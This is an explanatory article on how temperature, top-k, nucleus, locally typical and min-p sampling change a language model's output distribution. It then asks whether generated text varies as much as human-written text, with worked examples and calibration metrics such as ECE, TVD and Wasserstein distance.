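# How temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling affect a language model's representation of uncertainty

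## What do temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling do to a model's probabilities?

Given the text so far, a language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A decoding algorithm, or decoder, then uses those probabilities to produce text. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling are the most common decoding algorithms. Each changes the model's probabilities before a random draw, and so affects which texts a system can produce for a given prompt and how often. Researchers can read that spread of texts as the system's uncertainty about what to say. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the spread of texts that people write for the same prompt, and found that most common decoding settings had similar effects on how closely the two matched.

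### From next-token probabilities to a whole text

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A typical vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For every token *v* the model computes a score, or logit, *z<sub>v</sub>*, which may be any real number. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one:

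$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and assigns probability 0.50 to token A, 0.20 to B, 0.15 to C, 0.10 to D and 0.05 to E. Aboulalaâ compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths equal the probabilities. Here the pieces end at 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, so a dart that lands at 0.83 picks C. Decoders differ in how they resize the pieces before the throw.

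The chosen token joins the text, the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the draw yields a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length. The probability of the whole text *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* after a prompt *c* follows from the product rule:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

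Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. If the five probabilities stayed the same at every step, the text "A B E" would have probability 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.005. Even the most probable ten-token text, ten As in a row, would have probability 0.50 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand.

Ancestral sampling draws every token from the model's unmodified probabilities. It is called "ancestral" because each token is drawn only after its "ancestors" in the product. Aboulalaâ points out that no other rule produces exact samples from the fitted model, and *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes the results as unbiased samples, which is why the method is also commonly called unbiased sampling. "Unbiased" means only that texts appear as often as the model's own probabilities imply. If those probabilities misrepresent human language, unbiased samples reproduce the error.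 Greedy decoding, at the opposite extreme, takes the most probable token at every step with no randomness, so in the example it always writes A.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

A token's surprisal, in bits, is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*v*), which is 1 bit for A and 4.32 bits for E. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability. The five tokens have an entropy of 1.92 bits, about the same as 3.8 equally likely tokens would have. Greedy decoding has an entropy of zero, and five equally likely tokens would have the maximum, 2.32 bits. Giulianelli and colleagues caution that entropy does not describe uncertainty completely, because two different distributions can have the same entropy.

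### Temperature

Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

The form on the right is easier to work out by hand. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then divides each result by their total. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2. The five squares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.325, so the new probabilities are 0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. Entropy falls to 1.14 bits. At *T* = 2 the power is one half, and the same steps give 0.34, 0.21, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.11, with an entropy of 2.22 bits. Token A is originally ten times as probable as E, but a hundred times as probable at *T* = 0.5 and about three times at *T* = 2. The dart at 0.83, which lands on C under ancestral sampling, lands on B at *T* = 0.5 and on D at *T* = 2.

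In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) credit temperature sampling to 1985 work by Ackley and colleagues and to more recent work on text. Temperature controls randomness in text generation. A low temperature makes rare tokens rarer and reduces variety, and a high one does the reverse. At any temperature above zero, every token in a vocabulary of fifty thousand can still be sampled, however small its probability.

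Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show what the formula optimises. They describe a decoder as first choosing a distribution *q* over next tokens and only then drawing from it. Temperature sampling chooses the *q* that maximises

$$\sum_v q(v)\,z_v + T\,H(q)$$

with entropy in natural logarithms. The sum is largest when all the probability sits on the highest-scoring token, while the entropy term is largest when the probability is spread evenly. *T* sets the exchange rate between them. At *T* = 0 only the scores count, and the solution is greedy decoding. At *T* = 1 the solution is the model's own distribution. Top-k and nucleus sampling fit the same scheme with an added constraint, which forces *q* to be zero outside a permitted set of tokens.

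### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Setting some probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest is truncation. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, give the general formula. If *C* is the set of tokens that survive at a given step, then

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in C} p(u)} \text{ for } v \in C, \qquad q(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Truncation methods differ only in how they choose *C*.

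Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 3, it keeps tokens A, B and C. Their probabilities add up to 0.85, so dividing each by 0.85 gives new probabilities of 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18, with an entropy of 1.38 bits. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used top-k sampling with *k* = 10 to write stories from short prompts. They chose it because beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by extending several candidates in parallel, produced short, generic and repetitive stories, while fully random sampling occasionally inserted very unlikely words. Such mistakes did not appear in training, so the rest of the story suffered.

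A rough calculation by Aboulalaâ shows why implausible tokens matter in long texts. Suppose these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing one is 0.97^500, which is less than one in a million. One bad token can derail the rest of the text, because the model conditions every later token on it.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called this region the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together receive too much. They agreed with cutting it off but objected to a fixed *k*. A small *k* discards most of the reasonable next words when there are hundreds of them. When only one or two are reasonable, a large *k* lets in unsuitable words, and rescaling then raises their probability.

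Their alternative, nucleus or top-p sampling, fixes the amount of probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. It has four steps:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches the threshold *p*.
3. Discard all the remaining tokens.
4. Rescale the survivors so that they add up to one, and draw.

With *p* = 0.9 in the five-token example, the running total is 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, then 0.95. It passes the threshold at the fourth token, so only E is dropped. The remaining tokens' probabilities become 0.53, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.11, with an entropy of 1.72 bits. These tokens originally held 0.95 of the probability, more than the 0.9 requested, because the method cannot keep part of a token.

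Unlike top-k, nucleus sampling keeps a number of tokens that depends on the shape of the distribution. If A had probability 0.96 and the other four tokens 0.01 each, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep only A, whereas top-k with *k* = 3 would also keep two of the unlikely tokens. If all five tokens had probability 0.20, nucleus sampling would keep all of them, whereas top-k would discard two that were just as probable as the three it kept.

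Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that truncation, which discards tokens below a probability threshold, can guarantee that every token drawn has some probability in real language. They also noted that any such threshold discards some valid tokens. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) reports experiments in which changes of this kind raise a distribution's precision and lower its recall. A truncated model produces less text that people would not write, but it also loses some text that they would. The lost recall matters as much as the gained precision for representing uncertainty, since rare but legitimate continuations are part of the range of human responses.

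### Locally typical and min-p sampling

Locally typical sampling starts from a different idea about what the decoder should keep. Meister and colleagues argue that people avoid words that carry very little information as well as words that carry a great deal, and that the most probable text is often dull because it is so uninformative. Their method therefore favours tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy of the distribution, which is the surprisal one would expect on average. It computes the entropy *H*, sorts the tokens by the distance

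$$\bigl|-\log_2 p(v) - H\bigr|$$

from smallest to largest, and keeps tokens in that order until their total probability passes a threshold τ.

In the example, *H* is 1.92 bits. Token B, with a surprisal of 2.32 bits, is closest to *H*, followed by C, A, D and E. With τ = 0.3, the method keeps B and C and discards A, the most probable token. After rescaling, B has probability 0.57 and C 0.43. With τ = 0.9, it keeps A, B, C and D, the same set that nucleus sampling keeps at *p* = 0.9. Meister and colleagues also write the rule as a minimisation of the summed distances, which can give different results. At τ = 0.3, the minimisation would keep A alone, since its distance of 0.92 is less than the total of 1.21 for B and C. The figures here follow the standard implementation, which uses sorting.

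Min-p sampling is more recent. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed it for text at high temperatures, where nucleus sampling can let many unlikely tokens back in. The decoder finds the probability of the top token, *p*<sub>max</sub>, multiplies it by a base threshold *p*<sub>base</sub>, and keeps every token for which

$$p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

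The cut-off therefore rises when one token dominates and falls when the probability is spread over many tokens. In the example, a base threshold of 0.25 gives a cut-off of 0.125, which keeps A, B and C, as top-k does with *k* = 3. The values that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, 0.05 to 0.1, keep all five tokens. An earlier method, contrastive decoding, included a similar threshold.

One example in the min-p proposal is a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". The model assigned "light" a probability of 98.3%, and a temperature of 3 reduced that to 34.4%. At that temperature, nucleus sampling still allowed "water" and "moisture", while min-p left only "light" and "sunlight". In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed the human ratings behind the proposal and found that min-p beat the older methods in one of twelve comparisons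 after correcting for the number of tests. On a set of school mathematics problems, min-p showed no consistent advantage when they tried the same number of settings for each method. The evidence gives little support for the claim that min-p produces better text in general than other truncation methods.

The table gives the five-token example under each method. Some rows do not add up to exactly one because of rounding.

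| Setting | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.92 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.22 |
| Top-k, *k* = 3 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.3 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
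| Min-p, base 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |

### Settings that give greedy decoding or ancestral sampling

Temperature (between 0 and 1), top-k and nucleus sampling all become greedy decoding at one end of their range and ancestral sampling at the other (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020, *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*). Min-p does too, but locally typical sampling matches only one of the two.

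| Method | Greedy decoding | Ancestral sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | *T* approaches 0 | *T* = 1 |
| Top-k | *k* = 1 | *k* = size of the vocabulary |
| Nucleus | *p* approaches 0 | *p* = 1 |
| Locally typical | no setting guarantees it | τ = 1 |
| Min-p | base threshold = 1 | base threshold approaches 0 |

The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at exactly zero. Software that offers this setting usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *T* = 1 gives ancestral sampling, and raising the temperature further moves the distribution towards a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely.

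Nucleus sampling keeps only the top token at any step where that token's probability is at least *p*, so in the example every threshold up to 0.50 gives greedy decoding. A very small τ in locally typical sampling also leaves a single token, but it may not be the most probable one. In the example, τ = 0.1 keeps only B, so the decoder would choose B every time.

Many systems combine several of these methods, and the order matters. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature, top-k, nucleus. If temperature 2 comes first in the example, the four most probable tokens add up to only 0.89, so a nucleus threshold of 0.9 keeps all five. If the nucleus step comes first, it removes E before temperature is applied. Applying temperature before or after top-k gives the same result, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues report that, of the two human evaluations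 of min-p, the first applied temperature after truncation and the second applied it before, so the same settings could produce different distributions. A combined decoder is equivalent to ancestral sampling only when every setting is neutral. With a nucleus threshold of 1 and a temperature of 0.7, for example, it still sharpens the distribution.

### A model and a decoder together

None of these methods changes the model itself. They change the distribution from which the computer draws each token, and through the product rule they change the probability of every complete text. A language model together with a decoding algorithm is a generator, and a generator defines a distribution over whole texts:

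$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *q* is the next-token distribution after the decoder has modified it. In the simplified case where the same five probabilities recur at every step, the text "A B E" has probability 0.005 under ancestral sampling, 0.0007 at temperature 0.5 and 0.008 at temperature 2. Under top-k with *k* = 3 or nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 its probability is zero, because E can never appear. One model thus gives rise to many generators, and Giulianelli and colleagues treat each generator's distribution as its representation of uncertainty about what to write for a prompt.

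Under ancestral sampling, *Q* is the model's own distribution. Anyone with access to the model can compute a text's probability by multiplying its token probabilities, and can estimate the entropy of the whole distribution by averaging the surprisal of many sampled texts. Giulianelli and colleagues describe the distribution that results from top-k, nucleus or locally typical sampling as "hard (or impossible) to characterise", and add that the probability of an individual text is no longer easy to assess.

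Anyone who can see the model's full probabilities at every step can compute the probability of sampling a particular sequence of tokens. They repeat the truncation at each step, rescale the remaining probabilities, and multiply together those of the tokens in the sequence. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) writes out the distribution that a token-by-token decoder induces, and *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) gives the same product form for temperature. Nobody can compute the whole distribution this way, because a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of twenty tokens, too many to list or to add up their probabilities.

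People don't provide probabilities for the sentences they might have written, so only the sentences they did write are available. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore use samples to study both people and the generator. They draw several texts from the generator for a prompt, collect several that people wrote for the same prompt, and measure how much the texts differ from one another.

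## What does it mean for a model's uncertainty to match human variability?

When several people respond to the same prompt, their texts usually differ. Giulianelli and colleagues call this production variability and use it as a standard for generators, whose texts for a given prompt should differ from one another about as much as people's do. Checking this requires deciding which differences count.

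### Why people's responses differ

Giulianelli and colleagues name two sources of variation. People may want to say different things, and they may word the same thing differently. Asked "How is your day?", one person might answer "Fantastic, thank you!" and another "I asked you first", which has a different purpose. A third might answer "Going great, thanks", which has the same purpose as the first reply but different wording.

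The task determines how much both the content and the wording can vary. In translation, the source sentence almost completely determines what to say, so most of the variation is in the wording. In conversation, both can vary, because the next speaker may agree, refuse, ask a question or change the subject. The same person can also vary in both ways. An expert who simplifies the same sentence several times may paraphrase it once, reorder it the next time and then split it in two.

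*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) adds an earlier step, where the speaker works out what the prompt means. "I have a date" may refer to a fruit, an appointment or a day. A one-word Greek sentence can mean that he, she or it eats, so an English translator has to choose a pronoun. People who understand a question the same way may still answer differently because their backgrounds differ, for example when asked whether there should be guns at home.

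### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often sort uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing being predicted, so more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, so better data or a better model could reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the names to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. Giulianelli and colleagues treat human production variability as aleatoric. Even a perfect model of human language could not predict with certainty which of many reasonable replies a particular person will write.

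One common method of separating the two types uses several candidate models that all fit the training data. It averages their predictions and splits the entropy of that average into two parts:

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{disagreement}$$

The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement between them is the epistemic part. If two candidate models both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

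A language model normally supplies one distribution, and a wide spread in it looks the same whether it reflects real human variety or the model's ignorance. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, ask whether a uniform distribution means that all the answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises the same problem for question answering. Decoders work on this single distribution, so lowering the temperature narrows the spread of outputs in both cases.

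Researchers dispute the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no". Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between models would call it maximal, while those who count the remaining models would call it close to minimal. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates measured nearly the same thing.

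Whether variation counts as irreducible also depends on the set-up. A coin toss is random to an observer, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. Similarly, Baan, Daheim and colleagues note that stricter instructions to writers can reduce variation in text that researchers usually call irreducible. Human variability therefore depends on which people are writing and what instructions they are given.

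### Two meanings of calibration

A calibrated model's probabilities match how often something happens, but writers disagree about what that something is. Baan, Fernández and colleagues quote explanations that can be read in two ways. In one example, an event with 70% probability should occur 70% of the time, but the event could be either the model answering correctly or a person choosing a particular answer.

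Calibration to correctness compares confidence with accuracy over many inputs. Among all the predictions made with confidence *q*, a fraction *q* should be right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.9, for example, 90 should be right. Calibration to human variability compares the model with people on each input separately. For an input *x*, the probability *f*(*y*; *x*) that the model gives to an answer *y* should equal the share of people who would give that answer:

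$$f(y; x) = \Pr(Y = y \mid X = x) \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

The usual measure of calibration to correctness is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B<sub>m</sub>*, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

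*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) showed that expected calibration error (ECE) penalises a model for representing disagreement correctly. Suppose that, on every question in a test, 60 of 100 people choose A, 30 choose B and 10 choose C. Researchers commonly treat the majority answer, A, as correct. A model that predicts 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 matches people exactly. Its top answer is always A, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is only 0.60, and the gap gives it an ECE of 0.40. A model that gives A a probability of 1 has an ECE of zero, although it gives no probability to the answers that the other 40 people chose.

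They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how the second sentence in each pair relates to the first. The part they used has about 1,500 pairs and three possible labels. An "oracle" that reported the exact shares of human votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task. The pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the oracle's penalty would be smaller on easier pairs.

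Baan, Aziz and colleagues also applied temperature to RoBERTa's logits, with the same formula that a decoder uses. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03. They then measured how far the predictions were from the human votes, using total variation distance (TVD):

$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

TVD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. In the example with three answers, the fully confident model has a TVD of 0.40 from people. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature almost removed its calibration error as measured by ECE, but its average TVD from people fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer pairs had a nearly perfect match than before.

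If each question's correct answer were the choice of one randomly selected person, A would be right 60% of the time, and ECE would not penalise the oracle in this way. But ECE would still evaluate only the top answer's probability, averaged over many inputs, so a model could have a low ECE and still assign the wrong probabilities to all the other answers.

### Predicting the next word

*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compares language models' uncertainty about the next word with the variability in people's guesses. It uses the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short English passages. The corpus's creators cut each passage off after every word and had about 40 people guess the next one, which gives a distribution of human guesses for each of 2,687 contexts.

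Because people guess whole words and a token may be only part of one, Ilia and Aziz sampled enough tokens from each model to contain a complete word and kept the first word. They drew 1,000 samples per context from GPT-2 Small and 40 from BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. They ran BLOOM on only a random 669 of the contexts because their access to it was limited. They also tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) on a random 500 contexts in two ways, with 40 separate requests for one word and with a single request for a list of 40. For comparison, they split the human guesses for each context into two groups and measured the TVD between them.

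| Source of guesses | ECE against the passage's actual next word | Average TVD from people |
|---|---|---|
| Second group of people | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 further trained on Provo passages | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, separate requests | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, one list | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The TVD between the two human groups is well above zero partly because each group has only about 20 people, who will differ by chance. All the models were further from people than the two groups were from each other. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring it to the human level. GPT-2 did worst in contexts where people disagreed most. The pattern was similar when Ilia and Aziz grouped words by part of speech or by meaning, so the gap does not come only from the choice between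 synonyms.

Measured by ECE, however, GPT-2 was better calibrated than people. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 made ECE much worse and TVD slightly better. A decoder setting can therefore improve one kind of calibration while worsening the other.

Ilia and Aziz suspected that the mismatch arises because a model rarely sees the same context with several different continuations in training. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this by training two models, GPT-2 and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, on all the human guesses for part of the Provo Corpus. On the remaining passages, average TVD fell from 0.607 to 0.550 for GPT-2 and from 0.812 to 0.499 for Mistral. The TVD between two groups of people was 0.443. Training on the original passages, with one continuation per context, barely changed the models' TVD. Training on only the most common human guess gave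 0.556 for GPT-2 and 0.563 for Mistral. The variety of the guesses therefore mattered for Mistral, but most of GPT-2's improvement did not depend on it.

Larger models match human variability somewhat better. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared the Pythia family of models with at least 100 human completions for each of 3,085 sentences. The larger models were better at ranking the words that people gave. But even the best-fitting model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three out of four people chose.

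Other tests have found too little variety in models trained to follow instructions. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) asked three such models for the first word that comes to mind after a cue, 100 times per cue. For "beach", 100 people had given 30 different answers. At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 17, Llama gave 4, and Qwen, the largest of the three, gave only "sand". Across cues, a higher temperature made the answers more varied but less typical of people, so a model can match the amount of human variety with words that few people would choose.

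Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put similar requests to 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model was asked eight times to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' pooled answers were more concentrated than people's. Pooled answers show how similar the models are as a group, so they do not measure how much any one model's answers vary.

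Some studies ask a model to state what percentage of people would choose each answer, instead of sampling its answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) did this for instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from 20 surveys and experiments. Instruction tuning improved the predictions on questions where most people agreed, and made them worse where people were divided. However, stated percentages do not show how much a model's own answers will vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models could describe a distribution accurately and still give nearly the same answer on every call, a problem that only shows up over repeated calls.

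### Comparing whole texts

Single words either match or they don't. Stories and replies almost never match exactly, so the TVD between ten human stories and ten generated ones would nearly always be 1, however similar they were. Giulianelli and colleagues instead give each pair of texts a distance *k* between 0 and 1. They use three distances:

- Lexical distance is the share of words, or of two- or three-word sequences, in the two texts that have no match in the other text.
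- Syntactic distance is the same calculation on parts of speech, such as noun and verb.
- Semantic distance compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent each text's meaning. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

"The cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" have eight words in total. Only "cat" and "dog" have no match, so the lexical distance is 2/8 = 0.25. For two-word sequences, the distance is 4/6 = 0.67, because the changed word affects two of the three sequences in each sentence. The parts of speech are identical, so the syntactic distance is 0.

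For a prompt *x*, let *Y* and *Y′* be two human texts and *Ŷ* and *Ŷ′* two texts from the generator. The method compares three sets of distances:

$$H_k(x) = k(Y, Y') \qquad M_k(x) = k(\hat{Y}, \hat{Y}') \qquad C_k(x) = k(\hat{Y}, Y)$$

*H* is human variability, *M* is the generator's self-variability and *C* is the cross-variability between the generator and people. Each is a distribution of distances between pairs of texts. With ten human texts and ten generated ones, *H* and *M* each have 45 pairs and *C* has 100.

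In a well-calibrated generator, *M* and *C* are both distributed like *H*, so *C* should be about as large as the distances between different people's texts. Many automatic metrics instead reward a generator for being as close as possible to a human reference text, which favors a small *C*.

The simplest comparison subtracts one mean from the other:

$$\mu_{M_k(x)} - \mu_{H_k(x)}$$

A positive result means the generator varies too much for that prompt, and a negative one means it varies too little. The same subtraction works for *C*. But different distributions can have the same mean. Suppose four pairs of human texts have distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 because the writers fall into two camps, while all four pairs of generated texts have a distance of 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the difference is zero.

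Giulianelli and colleagues therefore also use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values must move to turn it into the other. For two lists of *n* values, sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$W_1(a, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|$$

In the example with two camps, every value has to move by 0.3, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. If the lists differ in length, each value carries an equal share of its own list's weight. The distance is in the same units as *k* and, unlike TVD, does not require sorting the values into bins. It does not show the direction of the difference, so the signed difference in means is still useful.

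Even two groups of people would not produce a Wasserstein distance of exactly zero. Giulianelli and colleagues divide the human texts for a prompt into two separate groups, compute the distances within each group, and take the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of distances. This human control group shows how large a difference to expect between people. Their dialogue dataset has no control because five replies per conversation are too few to divide.

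Giulianelli and colleagues could not estimate entropy, a seemingly simpler way to compare a generator with people, for most of the decoders they wanted to study. Estimating it for people would require a perfectly accurate model of how they write, which is what the comparison is meant to look for. Entropy calculated by counting the collected texts doesn't reflect how similar they are. Ten different stories, each seen once, give an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits, whether they are close paraphrases or have nothing in common. Distances between the texts distinguish these cases.

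### What each measure can miss

*M* and *C* can lead to opposite conclusions about the same generator. Suppose someone says they need to take a phone call, and people reply "Yes, go ahead, answer it", "Yes, we can talk later" and "Yes, that sounds quite urgent". Each reply has five words, and any two share only "yes", so eight of their ten words have no match and the lexical distance between them is 0.8.

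A generator that always replies "Yes, my uncle sells boats" shares only "yes" with each human reply, so every value of *C* is 0.8, as in *H*. The Wasserstein distance between *C* and *H* is therefore 0, a perfect score. The generator's own replies are identical, so every value of *M* is 0, and the Wasserstein distance between *M* and *H* is 0.8. Cross-variability does not detect that the generator has collapsed to a single reply.

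Self-variability has a different weakness, since it does not depend on the content of the human texts. A generator whose replies are 0.8 apart would match *H* perfectly on *M* even if the replies shared no words with the human texts. *C* would reveal this, because its values would all be 1.

| Generator | *M* | *C* | *W*<sub>1</sub>(*M*, *H*) | *W*<sub>1</sub>(*C*, *H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reply, 0.8 from each human reply | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
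| Varied replies that share no words with people's | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Varied replies about uncles and boats, each sharing only "yes" with the others and with people's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The last generator passes both tests but is useless. Giulianelli and colleagues found a less extreme case in their own data, where a chatbot's replies to a marriage proposal matched human variability well although a few were incoherent. Semantic distance would detect some nonsense that lexical distance misses, but it also measures only how far apart texts are.

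*M* and *C* are therefore most informative together. Giulianelli and colleagues used *C* for their main comparison of decoders and reported *M* in an appendix, so a decoder that made outputs too similar could look better in the main comparison than it should.

### Objections to human variability as a standard

Measured human variability depends on how researchers collect the texts. In the dialogue dataset that Giulianelli and colleagues used, the same person often wrote several replies to one conversation, under instructions to avoid short, generic ones. Both could make the replies more varied than ordinary conversation. The stories they used came from a Reddit forum where writers can read each other's work, which may have made the stories more alike. The same generator could therefore seem too varied compared with one dataset and not varied enough compared with another.

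The number of people also matters, because with 40 guesses per context, the smallest nonzero share a word can have is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A word that 1% of the population would choose has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, give this low resolution as one reason models' probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than human guesses do. Careless annotators also add variation, which Baan, Fernández and colleagues note is hard to separate from real disagreement.

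Pooled texts also mix variation between people with variation within each person. Suppose half of a population always answers A and the other half always answers B. A generator that gives each answer half the time matches the population, but no individual person behaves that way. If everyone instead chose between A and B at random each time, the pooled data would look the same. Both kinds of variation are substantial in human reasoning, according to *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), which also cites studies in which people gave more logical answers when tested again a week later. Giulianelli and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of variation, although their measures would work equally well on several texts from one person or a smaller group.

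Human variability may also be the wrong target for some uses. A researcher using a model to simulate a survey needs the full range of human answers, including mistaken ones, while a nurse checking a drug dose needs the correct answer every time. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) gives the example "What is a date?", where varied responses are appropriate because the question has several acceptable answers, unlike a question with only one. After Groot and colleagues trained Mistral and GPT-2 on varied human guesses, Mistral answered factual questions correctly less often, although GPT-2 improved moderately from a low level. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that models trained to match the distribution of people's survey answers could lose other abilities, including creative ones. Giulianelli and colleagues accept that the best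 level of variability for an application may differ from the human level.

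## Do different decoding algorithms produce different amounts of variability?

Different decoding algorithms do produce different amounts of variability. In the appendix to their study, Giulianelli and colleagues report self-variability, the distances between a generator's own outputs, and some decoders differ much more on this measure than on cross-variability, the distances between generated and human texts. The differences look small in the study's main figure, and they concluded from cross-variability that most popular decoders "all have a similar, limited effect" on how well a generator reproduces human variability.

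### Tasks, models and settings

The study covers four tasks with one model each. All four models came out between 2019 and 2022 and are small by current standards, so the results describe models of that period.

| Task | Prompts | Human texts per prompt | Average human text | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 500 news sentences | 10 | 22 words | OpusMT |
| Simplification | 2,000 sentences | 10 | 20 words | Flan-T5 large |
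| Stories | 759 story prompts | 5 to 92 | 660 words | GPT-2 large |
| Dialogue | 1,028 conversations | 5 | 11 words | DialoGPT |

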